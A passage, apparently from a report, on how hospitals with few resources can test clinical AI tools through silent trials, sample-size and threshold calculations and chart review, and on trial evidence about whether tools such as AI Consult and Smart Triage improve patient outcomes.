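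*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which of children's swollen kidneys will need surgery. The team worked at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, a large hospital with its own AI researchers. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the data used to build it. When the team ran it silently on 523 kidneys in 2020, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney.

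The new patients were younger, and the share of obstructed kidneys on the right side had changed, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The team had built the model on JPEG files, and the new images were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was about 0.91.

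An under-resourced hospital could have noticed the fault without a data scientist, though it could not have made that repair. By counting alerts on the first day, staff would have seen that the tool had flagged every patient, which would have been reason enough to stop the trial and call the vendor.

For each score, the hospital needs to store the patient's identifier, the time, the score and the software version. It also needs permission to run the test. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service that local governance teams could approve as a service evaluation because the output was hidden. Other countries have their own rules. A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found no formal guidance on silent trials of healthcare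 AI, so there is no agreed protocol to copy.

### How many patients the test needs

The size of the test depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the tool's sensitivity. The usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the sensitivity the hospital expects, d is the margin of error it will accept and n is the number of patients with the condition. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, the hospital needs

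n = 3.8416 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 61.5

or 62 septic patients. Only 2.5% of the example hospital's patients have sepsis, so it must include about 62/0.025 = 2,480 visits, which takes three weeks. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple the work, to 246 septic patients and nearly 12 weeks.

The hospital doesn't know the tool's true sensitivity in advance, and a lower one would require more patients. The safest plan is to assume a sensitivity of 50%, which requires the largest sample. The hospital would then need 97 septic patients, or about a month of visits.

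With a margin of 10 points, the three-week test can't distinguish a tool with 80% sensitivity from one with 75%, but it would reveal a serious failure. If the alert did as badly as Epic's first model did in Houston, it would flag about 26 of the 62 septic patients. The confidence interval would then run from 30% to 54%, far below the vendor's claim.

The obstacle is the reading. At ten minutes a chart, 2,480 charts take about 410 hours, or ten weeks of one doctor's full-time work.

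### Agreeing on who had sepsis

The doctors who read the charts need a written definition of sepsis, because different definitions can give quite different results for the same tool. They should not see the tool's scores, since a doctor who knows that a patient scored 90% will look harder for an infection.

Two doctors reading every chart would double the cost, so a second doctor can read a subset. Suppose both read the same 60 charts of flagged patients. They agree that eight patients had sepsis and 46 did not, and each finds sepsis in three patients whom the other considers free of it. They agree on 54 of 60 charts, or 90%, which looks very good. But each found sepsis in 11 charts, and two readers who picked 11 charts at random would agree on about 70% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

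kappa = (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The raw counts are easier to interpret. At least one reader found sepsis in 14 patients, and both found it in eight, so the PPV in this subset could be from 13% to 23%, depending on how the six disputed charts are resolved. The two doctors should discuss those charts, clarify the definition where it caused the dispute, and recheck any similar charts that only one of them has read.

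### Finding the patients the tool missed

If the vendor's claims hold, the alert will flag roughly 290 of the 2,480 visits, and 50 of those patients will have sepsis. The other 12 septic patients will be among the 2,190 unflagged visits. A faster design is to read all 290 flagged charts and a random 300 of the unflagged ones, which makes 590 charts and takes about 98 hours.

This design measures PPV well. With 50 septic patients among 290 flagged ones, PPV is 17%, give or take about four points. The design measures sensitivity badly because the random sample will contain only about two missed cases. Each one the doctors find represents about seven among all unflagged visits, so finding one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity estimate a lot.

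| Missed cases found in the 300 charts | Implied missed cases in all 2,190 | Estimated sensitivity | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 17% |
| 1 | 7 | 87% | 33% |
| 2 | 15 | 77% | 28% |
| 3 | 22 | 70% | 15% |
| 4 or more | 29 or more | 63% or less | 7% |

The true sensitivity is about 80% in every row. One time in six, the hospital would find no missed cases and might conclude that the alert catches everyone.

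Much larger studies have the same problem. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people in Uganda who were screened for tuberculosis with software that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 1. The researchers took sputum only from people who scored above a threshold, which was 0.1 for most of the study. Since 83% of participants scored below that, the researchers had to assume how many low scorers had tuberculosis. The software's sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 was 79.1% if one in 1,000 low scorers had the disease and 65.6% if three in 1,000 did. Specificity was 94.8% under both assumptions.

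A hospital can improve its chances of finding missed cases by looking where they are most likely to be. Staff search the unflagged visits for deaths, transfers to intensive care, blood cultures and discharge diagnoses of serious infection, and a doctor reads every chart the search turns up. Suppose the search turns up 150 of the 2,190 unflagged visits, including nine of the 12 missed cases. Reading those charts would take 25 hours and find nine cases, whereas 50 hours spent on the random sample would find about two.

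The search is biased, though, because it finds patients whose infection somebody recognized, or who died or got much worse in the hospital. It misses septic patients whom staff sent home and who died at home, which is the kind of mistake the hospital most needs to know about. With nine missed cases instead of 12, the estimated sensitivity rises to 50/59, or 85%, and it would be even higher at a hospital that orders few blood cultures.

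The safest course is to read both the 150 charts from the search and a random 300 of the remaining 2,040. The random sample will probably contain no missed cases. As a rule of thumb, if none of n charts contains a case, the true rate is probably no higher than 3/n (with 95% confidence). Here that limit is 1%, or about 20 more missed cases. Sensitivity could then be as low as 50/79, or 63%, so the hospital should report a range from 63% to 85%. This range still leaves out chance variation in the cases the hospital did find. In total, staff would read 740 charts, which takes about 123 hours.

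### Choosing a threshold that staff can answer

The vendor's default threshold may produce more alerts than the nurses can answer. Because the silent trial stores every score, the hospital can compare several thresholds without running the tool again. The figures below are invented and assume three shifts a day and five minutes of a nurse's time per alert.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per shift | Nurse minutes per shift | Missed septic patients in ten days |
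|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 8.7 | 44 | 3 |
| Vendor's default | 80% | 90% | 4.7 | 24 | 6 |
| High | 60% | 96% | 2.2 | 11 | 12 |

Lowering the threshold from high to the default gives the nurses about 13 extra alerts, or just over an hour of work, for each additional septic patient the tool catches. Lowering it again, from the default to low, gives them 40 extra alerts, or more than three hours of work, for each additional patient. If the nurses can spare half an hour a shift, they can use the default but not the low threshold. Alerts will also cluster at busy times, so the managers should look at the worst evenings as well as the average.

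To judge a lower threshold, the doctors need to have read charts of patients who scored between it and the default. In this example, about 250 patients would score in that range over three weeks, including about six of the 12 missed cases. If the doctors have time to read only a few extra charts, charts from this group are good ones to choose.

A threshold that fits one set of patients may not fit the next. Kwong and colleagues set their threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because their clinicians considered missed cases especially harmful. In the second silent trial, the same rule gave a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 54%. The example hospital could choose its threshold using the first two weeks of data and check the number of alerts in the third week.

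### Tuberculosis software and the local threshold

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a clear example of a tool whose users choose the threshold locally. The software gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above the threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. A low threshold catches more cases but can send the laboratory more samples than it can test.

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises programmes to calibrate the threshold locally when they introduce the software, then keep monitoring its results. (Calibration here means choosing a threshold, not checking predicted risks against observed rates.) WHO's toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, explains how to do a full study. Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists four strategies, ranging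 from comprehensive research to "set and forget".

Copying another programme's threshold is risky because, as the Stop TB Partnership explains, a score of 30 from one product doesn't mean the same as a 30 from another. The same threshold can also perform differently in two versions of one product. In preliminary results the Partnership published for the product CAD4TB, a threshold of 50 gave a sensitivity of 97% in version 6 and 90% in version 7.

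Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, consider the WHO toolkit the most rigorous method but say it may be impractical for some programmes. They tried a simpler method in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila, where Médecins Sans Frontières and the city's health department used a truck with an X-ray machine to screen people. This was community screening with an international charity's support, so a public hospital would probably find the same work harder.

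Before the software arrived, radiologists on a screening truck had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran those 641 X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have sent about as many people for testing as the radiologists had. The team started at 25 to catch more cases. The truck screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could test only 30 of them, or about 35%.

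After two weeks the software had referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. This was weak evidence, because with so few people the true rate could have been from about 27% to 48%. But a mistake would have mattered little, since the team kept counting and could change the threshold again. The team also bought two more testing machines and hired technicians to run them, which is the other way to deal with too many referrals.

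Eight months later the team raised the threshold to 32. For every 1,000 people screened, referrals fell from 326 to 247 and confirmed cases from 49 to 42. If the people screened before and after the change were otherwise alike, the programme missed one more case for about every 12 referrals it avoided.

This method is cheap because it needs no reference outcome at the start, but that is also its main weakness. Software that matches the radiologists' referral rate may not refer the same people, or the right ones. People who scored below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms, so the team couldn't know how many cases the software missed. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues collected sputum from people who scored well below the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, so they could estimate the effect of lowering it. If one in 1,000 of the lowest scorers had tuberculosis, lowering the threshold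 to 0.1 would raise sensitivity from 79.1% to 89.9% and reduce specificity from 94.8% to 83.6%.

### Comparing groups of patients

A tool can do well on average but badly for some patients. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, report that tuberculosis software is more likely to miss people without symptoms and some people with HIV, whose disease may show less clearly on an X-ray. In people who have had tuberculosis before, old scars can cause false alarms.

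Small hospitals will rarely have enough cases to measure such differences. Kwong and colleagues found a sensitivity of 100% for girls in their second silent trial, but only six of the girls' kidneys were obstructed. Six out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. Sensitivity was also 100% for children with swelling on both sides, but this was based on a single obstructed kidney. If 12 of the example hospital's 62 septic patients were children, the margin of error for the tool's sensitivity in children would be about 23 percentage points.

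The hospital can still compare groups on measures that don't depend on chart review. Using all 2,480 visits, it can check how many patients in each group got no score, how long the score took and how many patients the tool flagged. If 5% of adults but 40% of children have no score because nurses rarely record children's blood pressure, the hospital has found a serious problem.

When groups differ, a hospital could set a separate threshold for each. Sung and colleagues tested this approach by age and sex. A score of 0.47 in a man under 40 carried about the same probability of a positive sputum test as 0.89 in a woman of 40 or over. Yet using four thresholds instead of one raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. For most small hospitals, that gain would not justify the added complexity.

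### Deciding by criteria written beforehand

Managers should write down what the tool must achieve before anyone sees the results, because after paying for a licence and spending three weeks on a trial they will be tempted to accept any result. The example hospital's criteria and invented results might look like this.

| Measure | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a score within 30 minutes of arrival | at least 90% | 84% |
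| Alerts per shift | no more than 6 | 4.7 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | at least 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Lowest plausible sensitivity | at least 60% | 63% |
| Septic patients flagged before staff suspected sepsis | at least 10 | 14 |

The last criterion matters because an alert is of little use if it only flags patients the nurses have already moved to the front of the queue. To measure it, the doctors note when each septic patient's chart first mentions a suspected infection.

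The alert meets four of the five criteria, and its accuracy is acceptable. But one patient in six does not get a score in time, and the hospital said beforehand that it would not go live in that case. It should find out why the vital signs are late, fix the problem and repeat the count for a week or two, which requires no further chart review.

In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend that before a tool goes live, a hospital decide which results would make it pause the tool and how staff would work without it.

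### Whether every hospital must test

Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project to write guidance for silent trials, wants these trials to be a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that hospitals should always test the models they buy or build. He says models based purely on biology ought to work everywhere, but a model that depends on how a hospital operates, such as one that predicts sepsis, is bound to behave differently in a new hospital.

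The strongest reason for universal testing is that many failures originate in the hospital itself. A vendor's study can't show that a particular hospital saves its images in another format or gets its white-cell counts six hours late. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, say that results from one site, or even several, will not predict performance in critical access hospitals or in low- and middle-income countries. Even Shah's first group seems to need some local work, judging by tuberculosis software. Its input, a chest X-ray, is about as close to pure biology as an input can be, but programmes still need to set their own thresholds.

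The practical case for relying on a shared test is strong, although few people argue outright that a hospital may skip local testing. The smallest hospitals have too few patients for a useful local test. A hospital with 20 emergency visits a day and a sepsis rate of 0.9% would need almost a year to see 62 septic patients. In three weeks it would expect about four, and a good result with so few could falsely reassure managers. The doctor reading the charts might also be the only one on duty. A strict requirement to test locally could lead such a hospital to give up a useful tool, or to fill in a form without doing the test.

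Joyce and colleagues ask for "local validation or other relevant testing results" and say that testing on the hospital's own patients is ideal but may not always be possible. They also point to an American College of Radiology registry that collects results from certain AI tools at many organizations and reports back to each one. Because the registry has more data than a single hospital, it can identify trends sooner.

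Much of the dispute can be resolved by separating the measurements that need many septic patients from those that don't. Sensitivity and differences between groups do, so a small hospital can reasonably rely on a pooled study of similar hospitals if someone other than the vendor has checked it. Missing inputs, late scores and the number of alerts per shift depend on the hospital, and staff can measure them in a week or two without reading charts. There seems to be no good reason for any hospital to skip those checks, since one without time for them will probably also struggle to answer the alerts.

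## Whether the tools improve care

Even an accurate tool helps a patient only if somebody sees its output in time, believes it, acts on it and has a treatment to give. Accuracy studies don't measure any of these steps. Fewer studies have tracked what happens to patients afterwards, and their results are more modest than the accuracy figures might lead a manager to expect.

### From a correct alert to a treated patient

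Vyonne Njeri is a clinical officer in Nairobi, one of the diploma-trained practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A message from AI Consult, an AI tool, recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect and started treatment, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The message helped because Njeri read it before the boy went home and could refer him to a specialist.

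At the example hospital, many septic patients would drop out of the count before the last step. In its three-week silent trial, the sepsis alert flagged 50 of 62 septic patients, 14 of them before staff suspected sepsis. The last three rows below are further invented figures for what might happen once the alert is live.

| Step | Septic patients remaining |
|---|---|
| Arrive within three weeks | 62 |
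| The alert flags them | 50 |
| The alert comes before staff suspect sepsis | 14 |
| A nurse sees the alert in time | 12 |
| The nurse agrees and calls a doctor | 9 |
| A doctor is free and the antibiotic is in stock | 6 |

Six patients treated faster in three weeks is about 104 a year. If faster treatment saves one in 20 of them, the alert saves about five lives a year. Over the same three weeks, an upgrade that raised sensitivity from 80% to 90% would flag six more septic patients, but at the same rates fewer than one of them would get faster treatment. Fixing only the last step, so that a doctor and antibiotics were always available, would help three more patients.

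Penda Health, the private clinic network where Njeri works, found several problems when it introduced AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda first considered running the tool when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Later, responses slowed as more clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers had to rewrite the code to bring the average wait under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so any advice came too late. Many also left the most serious alerts unresolved until managers began coaching them.

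Public hospitals may not have the treatment a patient needs. *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children* (Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) reports that drug stock-outs and staff shortages were the main causes of delay at a Kenyan and a Ugandan public hospital that had introduced a digital triage tool. Some families also couldn't pay for the drugs. The Ugandan hospital installed an emergency medicine cabinet that staff could open when the pharmacy was closed.

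### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

AI Consult is one of the few tools of its kind to have been tested in a randomized trial that measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics in and around Nairobi to work with the tool (52 officers) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomized clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who used the tool for only some patients might apply what they learned from it to the others.

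The tool ran inside the clinics' electronic record system. As a clinician filled in the record, the tool sent the entries, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It then showed a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem the model had found. The clinician could ignore the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

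Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

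The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. In narrower checks, however, clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs, or finding and treating high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. The panel judged 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases.

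The language model cost four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents per patient by which antibiotic spending was lower with the tool. The four cents does not cover the record system, the internet connection or the people who maintained the software, and a hospital that still uses paper records would have to pay for all of them.

Penda's clinics are private, urban and well run, with regular audits and feedback to clinicians. Patients who needed emergency stabilization could not join the trial. A public hospital might gain more from the tool, because its clinicians have less support and may make more errors that the tool could catch. But the hospital may not have the test or drug that the tool recommends, which would reduce the benefit. We can't tell from the trial which effect would be larger.

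### Why the crude and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The crude failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, yet the adjusted odds ratio suggests that the tool reduced failures. This can happen when failure rates differ between clinics and the two groups are spread unevenly across them. Here is an invented trial with two clinics, one of which sees sicker patients.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
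|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

In each clinic, the failure rate is about a quarter lower with the tool. The combined rate is higher with the tool only because it was used mostly at the clinic with sicker patients. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within the same clinic and then combining the results.

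The Kenyan clinics were unevenly split in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, but the count is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Differences between individual clinicians could have had a similar effect.

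The adjusted figure is better because it accounts for differences between the groups and came from the trial's main analysis, though it is based on only 196 failures. The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

### Fewer errors but similar outcomes

An earlier study in the same network seemed more encouraging. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult in early 2025. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The raters found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study, employed some of the authors, and selected the raters. In the later trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

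Patients' own reports showed less difference. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered these calls.

Error ratings and outcomes can differ partly because most errors in primary care do no visible harm within two weeks. The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 55% of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of patients who answered the calls were no better. For example, prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the cold goes away anyway. Untreated high blood pressure can do serious harm, but usually years later.

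Another reason is that raters judge what the clinician wrote. They can't hear a cough that the clinician didn't record, and they may give a better rating to a plan that the patient can't afford to follow. In the later trial, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did.

It is also possible that outcomes improved a little and both studies were too small to show it.

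### Nigerian physicians who saw the same patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether good notes mean good care in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, covers 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received advice from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the patient independently, provided the treatment, and rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which one had used the advice.

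The health workers changed prescriptions in 54% of visits, and in 95% they said the tool's advice had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the share was only about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medication fell from 38% to 36%, while the number of unhelpful tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. These ratings come from 450 visits, because a software fault had disrupted the random order of the plans in the first weeks.

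Academic doctors who had not met the patients also rated the plans for 59 visits. The researchers chose these visits because the physicians had found either serious potential harm or a large change between the two versions. The academic doctors and the physicians reached different conclusions about the same plans.

| Raters | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
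| Academic doctors reading the notes | 63% | 16 points fewer |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | 4 points fewer, within chance |

Much of the disagreement seems to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors thought the extra care recommended by the model would help these patients more than the physicians thought it would. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

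The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them, to get a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. After the model's advice, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, which would have found one case, and 15 more urine tests, which would also have found one. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Treatment was not significantly better matched to the patients who needed it.

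Of the model's suggested changes, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones.

The study can't show how the health workers' plans would have affected patients, because no patient received treatment based on them. The physicians may also have been wrong in some cases, and the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. Even so, it gives a hospital good reason not to rely on note reviews alone. A senior clinician who examines 50 patients after a colleague has used the tool could learn things they would miss in a much larger review of notes.

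### Triage and sepsis alerts in emergency departments

Evidence on patient outcomes is even thinner for AI triage. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found six studies, from South Korea, Germany, Greece, Taiwan and China. Most measured speed or accuracy, and none showed that patients did better. In the Chinese study, the share of patients sorted wrongly fell from 1.2% to 0.9%, about one fewer error per 330 patients. In South Korea, software that turned nurses' speech into notes made documentation 19% faster.

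The review's abstract says that machine learning reduced wrong triage by "0.3-8.9%", but the 8.9% appears to be a mistake, because in the review's table it is the share of patients whom a German symptom-checking app under-triaged. The reviewers list patient-centred outcomes among the main gaps in the evidence.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a before-and-after study of a sepsis alert at a large US children's health system, did measure deaths. When the alert appeared, nurses called the team together to assess the child. The study reports that children with sepsis got fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the alert went live. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance.

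The share of septic children who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but this could be chance. The study covered almost 600,000 emergency visits but had only 97 deaths to compare. It also had no comparison hospital, so other changes in care during those years might explain the faster treatment.

### Smart Triage in public hospitals

Smart Triage is the example here that most resembles what an under-resourced hospital might introduce. A health worker enters nine measurements and signs for a child into a mobile app, which predicts the child's risk of needing admission. Separate rules catch danger signs that the prediction might miss. The child's carer gets a red, yellow or green lanyard with a Bluetooth tag. A dashboard shows staff where the most urgent children are and how long they have waited.

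Ansermino and colleagues tested Smart Triage in four public hospitals with more than 18,000 children. One hospital in Kenya and one in Uganda introduced it along with staff training, weekly reports and changes to how patients moved through the department. A second hospital in each country continued with its usual care. The main measure was the time from arrival to intravenous antimicrobials (drugs against infection, given into a vein). The table gives the estimated median times, in minutes, at the start and end of the period when the tool was in use.

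| Hospital | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, with Smart Triage | 171 | 73 |
| Kenya, comparison | 239 | 289 |
| Uganda, with Smart Triage | 234 | 246 |
| Uganda, comparison | 222 | 209 |

The fall of 98 minutes in Kenya is large partly because it began from an unusually high point. The tool went live during the December holidays, when the hospital was short of staff and the estimated time had just jumped from about 97 minutes to 171. The final figure is therefore only about 24 minutes below the level before the jump. The median time over the whole period with the tool was 123 minutes, compared with 115 before it. The better evidence for the tool is that times at the comparison hospital got worse while those at the Smart Triage hospital improved.

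An early gain in Uganda did not last. Nurses in Kenya and junior doctors in Uganda went on strike during the study, and COVID-19 disrupted supplies and delayed data collection at the Ugandan comparison hospital.

Deaths within seven days fell at both hospitals that used Smart Triage. In Kenya, they fell from 29 of 2,856 children (1.0%) to 10 of 3,428 (0.3%). The paper describes this as a 25% reduction, but the counts work out to a 71% reduction, and two of the baseline percentages in its table seem to be swapped. In Uganda, deaths fell from 11 of 1,408 children to 4 of 1,903.

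These are small numbers, and mortality was not the study's main outcome. Admissions also fell by nearly half in Kenya and a third in Uganda. The researchers think staff may have followed the triage criteria more closely and relied less on personal preference. But if the children who came later were less ill, both admissions and deaths would have fallen even without the tool.

*Improving pediatric care in Uganda with a digital platform* (Goertzen, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) covers 121,521 children over five years at Holy Innocents Children's Hospital, a private non-profit hospital in Mbarara, Uganda. The median time to antimicrobials fell from 77.6 to 53.6 minutes, and mortality among admitted children fell from 5.1% in the first month to 2.6% in the last.

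During those years the hospital also went from two to four nurses per shift, hired two more doctors, added consulting space and began giving the first dose before children went to the ward. Without a comparison hospital, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the software, which a manager choosing between the app and two extra nurses per shift would need to know.

The hospitals in the study do at least still use Smart Triage regularly, according to BC Children's Hospital Research Institute's *Smart Triage program supports children’s health in Uganda and Kenya*, an account from the platform's developers. The developers are working with Uganda's health ministry to build the platform into the ministry's electronic record system.

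### Study designs a poor hospital can afford

The cheapest design compares average results before and after the tool goes live, but evaluators can then mistake an improvement that was already under way for an effect of the tool. Suppose the example hospital switches its alert on at the start of month 4 and records these median times to antibiotics for septic patients.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
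|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 150 | 140 | 130 | 120 | 110 | 100 |

Times were already falling by ten minutes a month before the alert was introduced, and that trend alone would have produced the same results for months 4 to 6. The fall in the average from 140 minutes to 110 is therefore not evidence that the alert saves half an hour.

An interrupted time series guards against this error. Staff measure the same thing at regular intervals before and after go-live, extend the earlier trend forward, and compare it with the later measurements. They can do this with a spreadsheet and a graph, though they need more than three measurements both before and after go-live. A year of monthly figures before go-live would also reveal seasonal changes, such as a rise in fevers during the rains.

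Measuring care can change how staff work. In the Smart Triage study, the estimated time to antimicrobials fell by 57 minutes at the Kenyan intervention hospital and by 133 minutes at the comparison hospital before either had the tool. The researchers suspect that staff worked faster because data were being collected, with timekeepers in the treatment room. A hospital should therefore start measuring well before it introduces a tool and wait for the times to settle. Taking times from existing records, where they are reliable, would reduce the problem.

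A time series can still mislead if something else changes in the same month as go-live, such as a strike or a delivery of drugs. A comparison series from a similar hospital helps. If no similar hospital will share its figures, the example hospital could track how long its own patients with broken bones wait for pain relief. A staff shortage would slow treatment for both fracture and sepsis patients, while the sepsis alert should speed up treatment only for those with sepsis. If fracture patients start waiting longer after go-live, the alerts may be taking nurses away from them.

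Staggered introduction, which researchers call a stepped-wedge design, protects better against such coincidences. It suits a deterioration alert that a hospital plans to use on several wards anyway. Managers draw lots to decide the order in which the wards start, each at a different time.

| Ward | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | on | on | on |
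| B | off | off | on | on |
| C | off | off | off | on |

If a strike begins in month 5, it affects wards with the alert and a ward without it, so staff can compare them over the same weeks. Drawing lots for the order of wards stops managers from starting with the keenest one, where results might have improved anyway. The drawback is small, because the hospital only delays the tool on some wards. The hospital can also fix early problems on one ward before the others start.

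This design has weaknesses too. Nurses who move between wards take new habits with them, which makes the tool's effect look smaller. With only three wards, one unusual ward can distort the result. The analysis must also allow for changes over time, because most of the months without the tool come early. A hospital without a statistician could ask a university to help with the analysis, ideally before the first ward starts using the tool.

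The example hospital has only one emergency department, where staff share patients, so a time series with a comparison group is the more practical way to evaluate its sepsis alert.

### Why deaths and rare harms need so many patients

A hospital also has to choose an outcome that it can measure with the patients it has. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

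n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool. Suppose 30% of the example hospital's septic patients now get antibiotics within an hour, and the alert raises this to 40%. This fits the earlier estimate that about one in ten would get faster treatment. The hospital needs 353 septic patients before the alert goes live and 353 after. It sees about 90 a month, so this takes roughly eight months, or somewhat longer once the analysis allows for trends.

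If 15% of septic patients die and the alert saves the five lives a year estimated above, the death rate would fall to about 14.5%. The hospital would need about 79,000 septic patients in each group to detect that change, and it would take 144 years to see that many. It should measure the time to antibiotics instead, provided there is good evidence from elsewhere that faster treatment saves lives.

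The Kenyan trial had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would have taken about 36,000 patients, with similar allowances for dropouts and differences between clinicians. For rarer events such as hospital admission and death, they estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public the figure was about 139,000.

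Rare harms are just as hard to detect. The trial's reviewers linked none of the serious adverse events to AI Consult. But even if no such harm occurred among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,560, by the rule of thumb used earlier for unflagged charts (3/n). At a hospital with 43,800 emergency visits a year, that would be 28 patients harmed a year. Comparing overall rates would probably not reveal them, so staff need to review each serious event to see whether the tool's advice played a part, as Penda did when it first introduced AI Consult.

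## Defining a clinician override procedure

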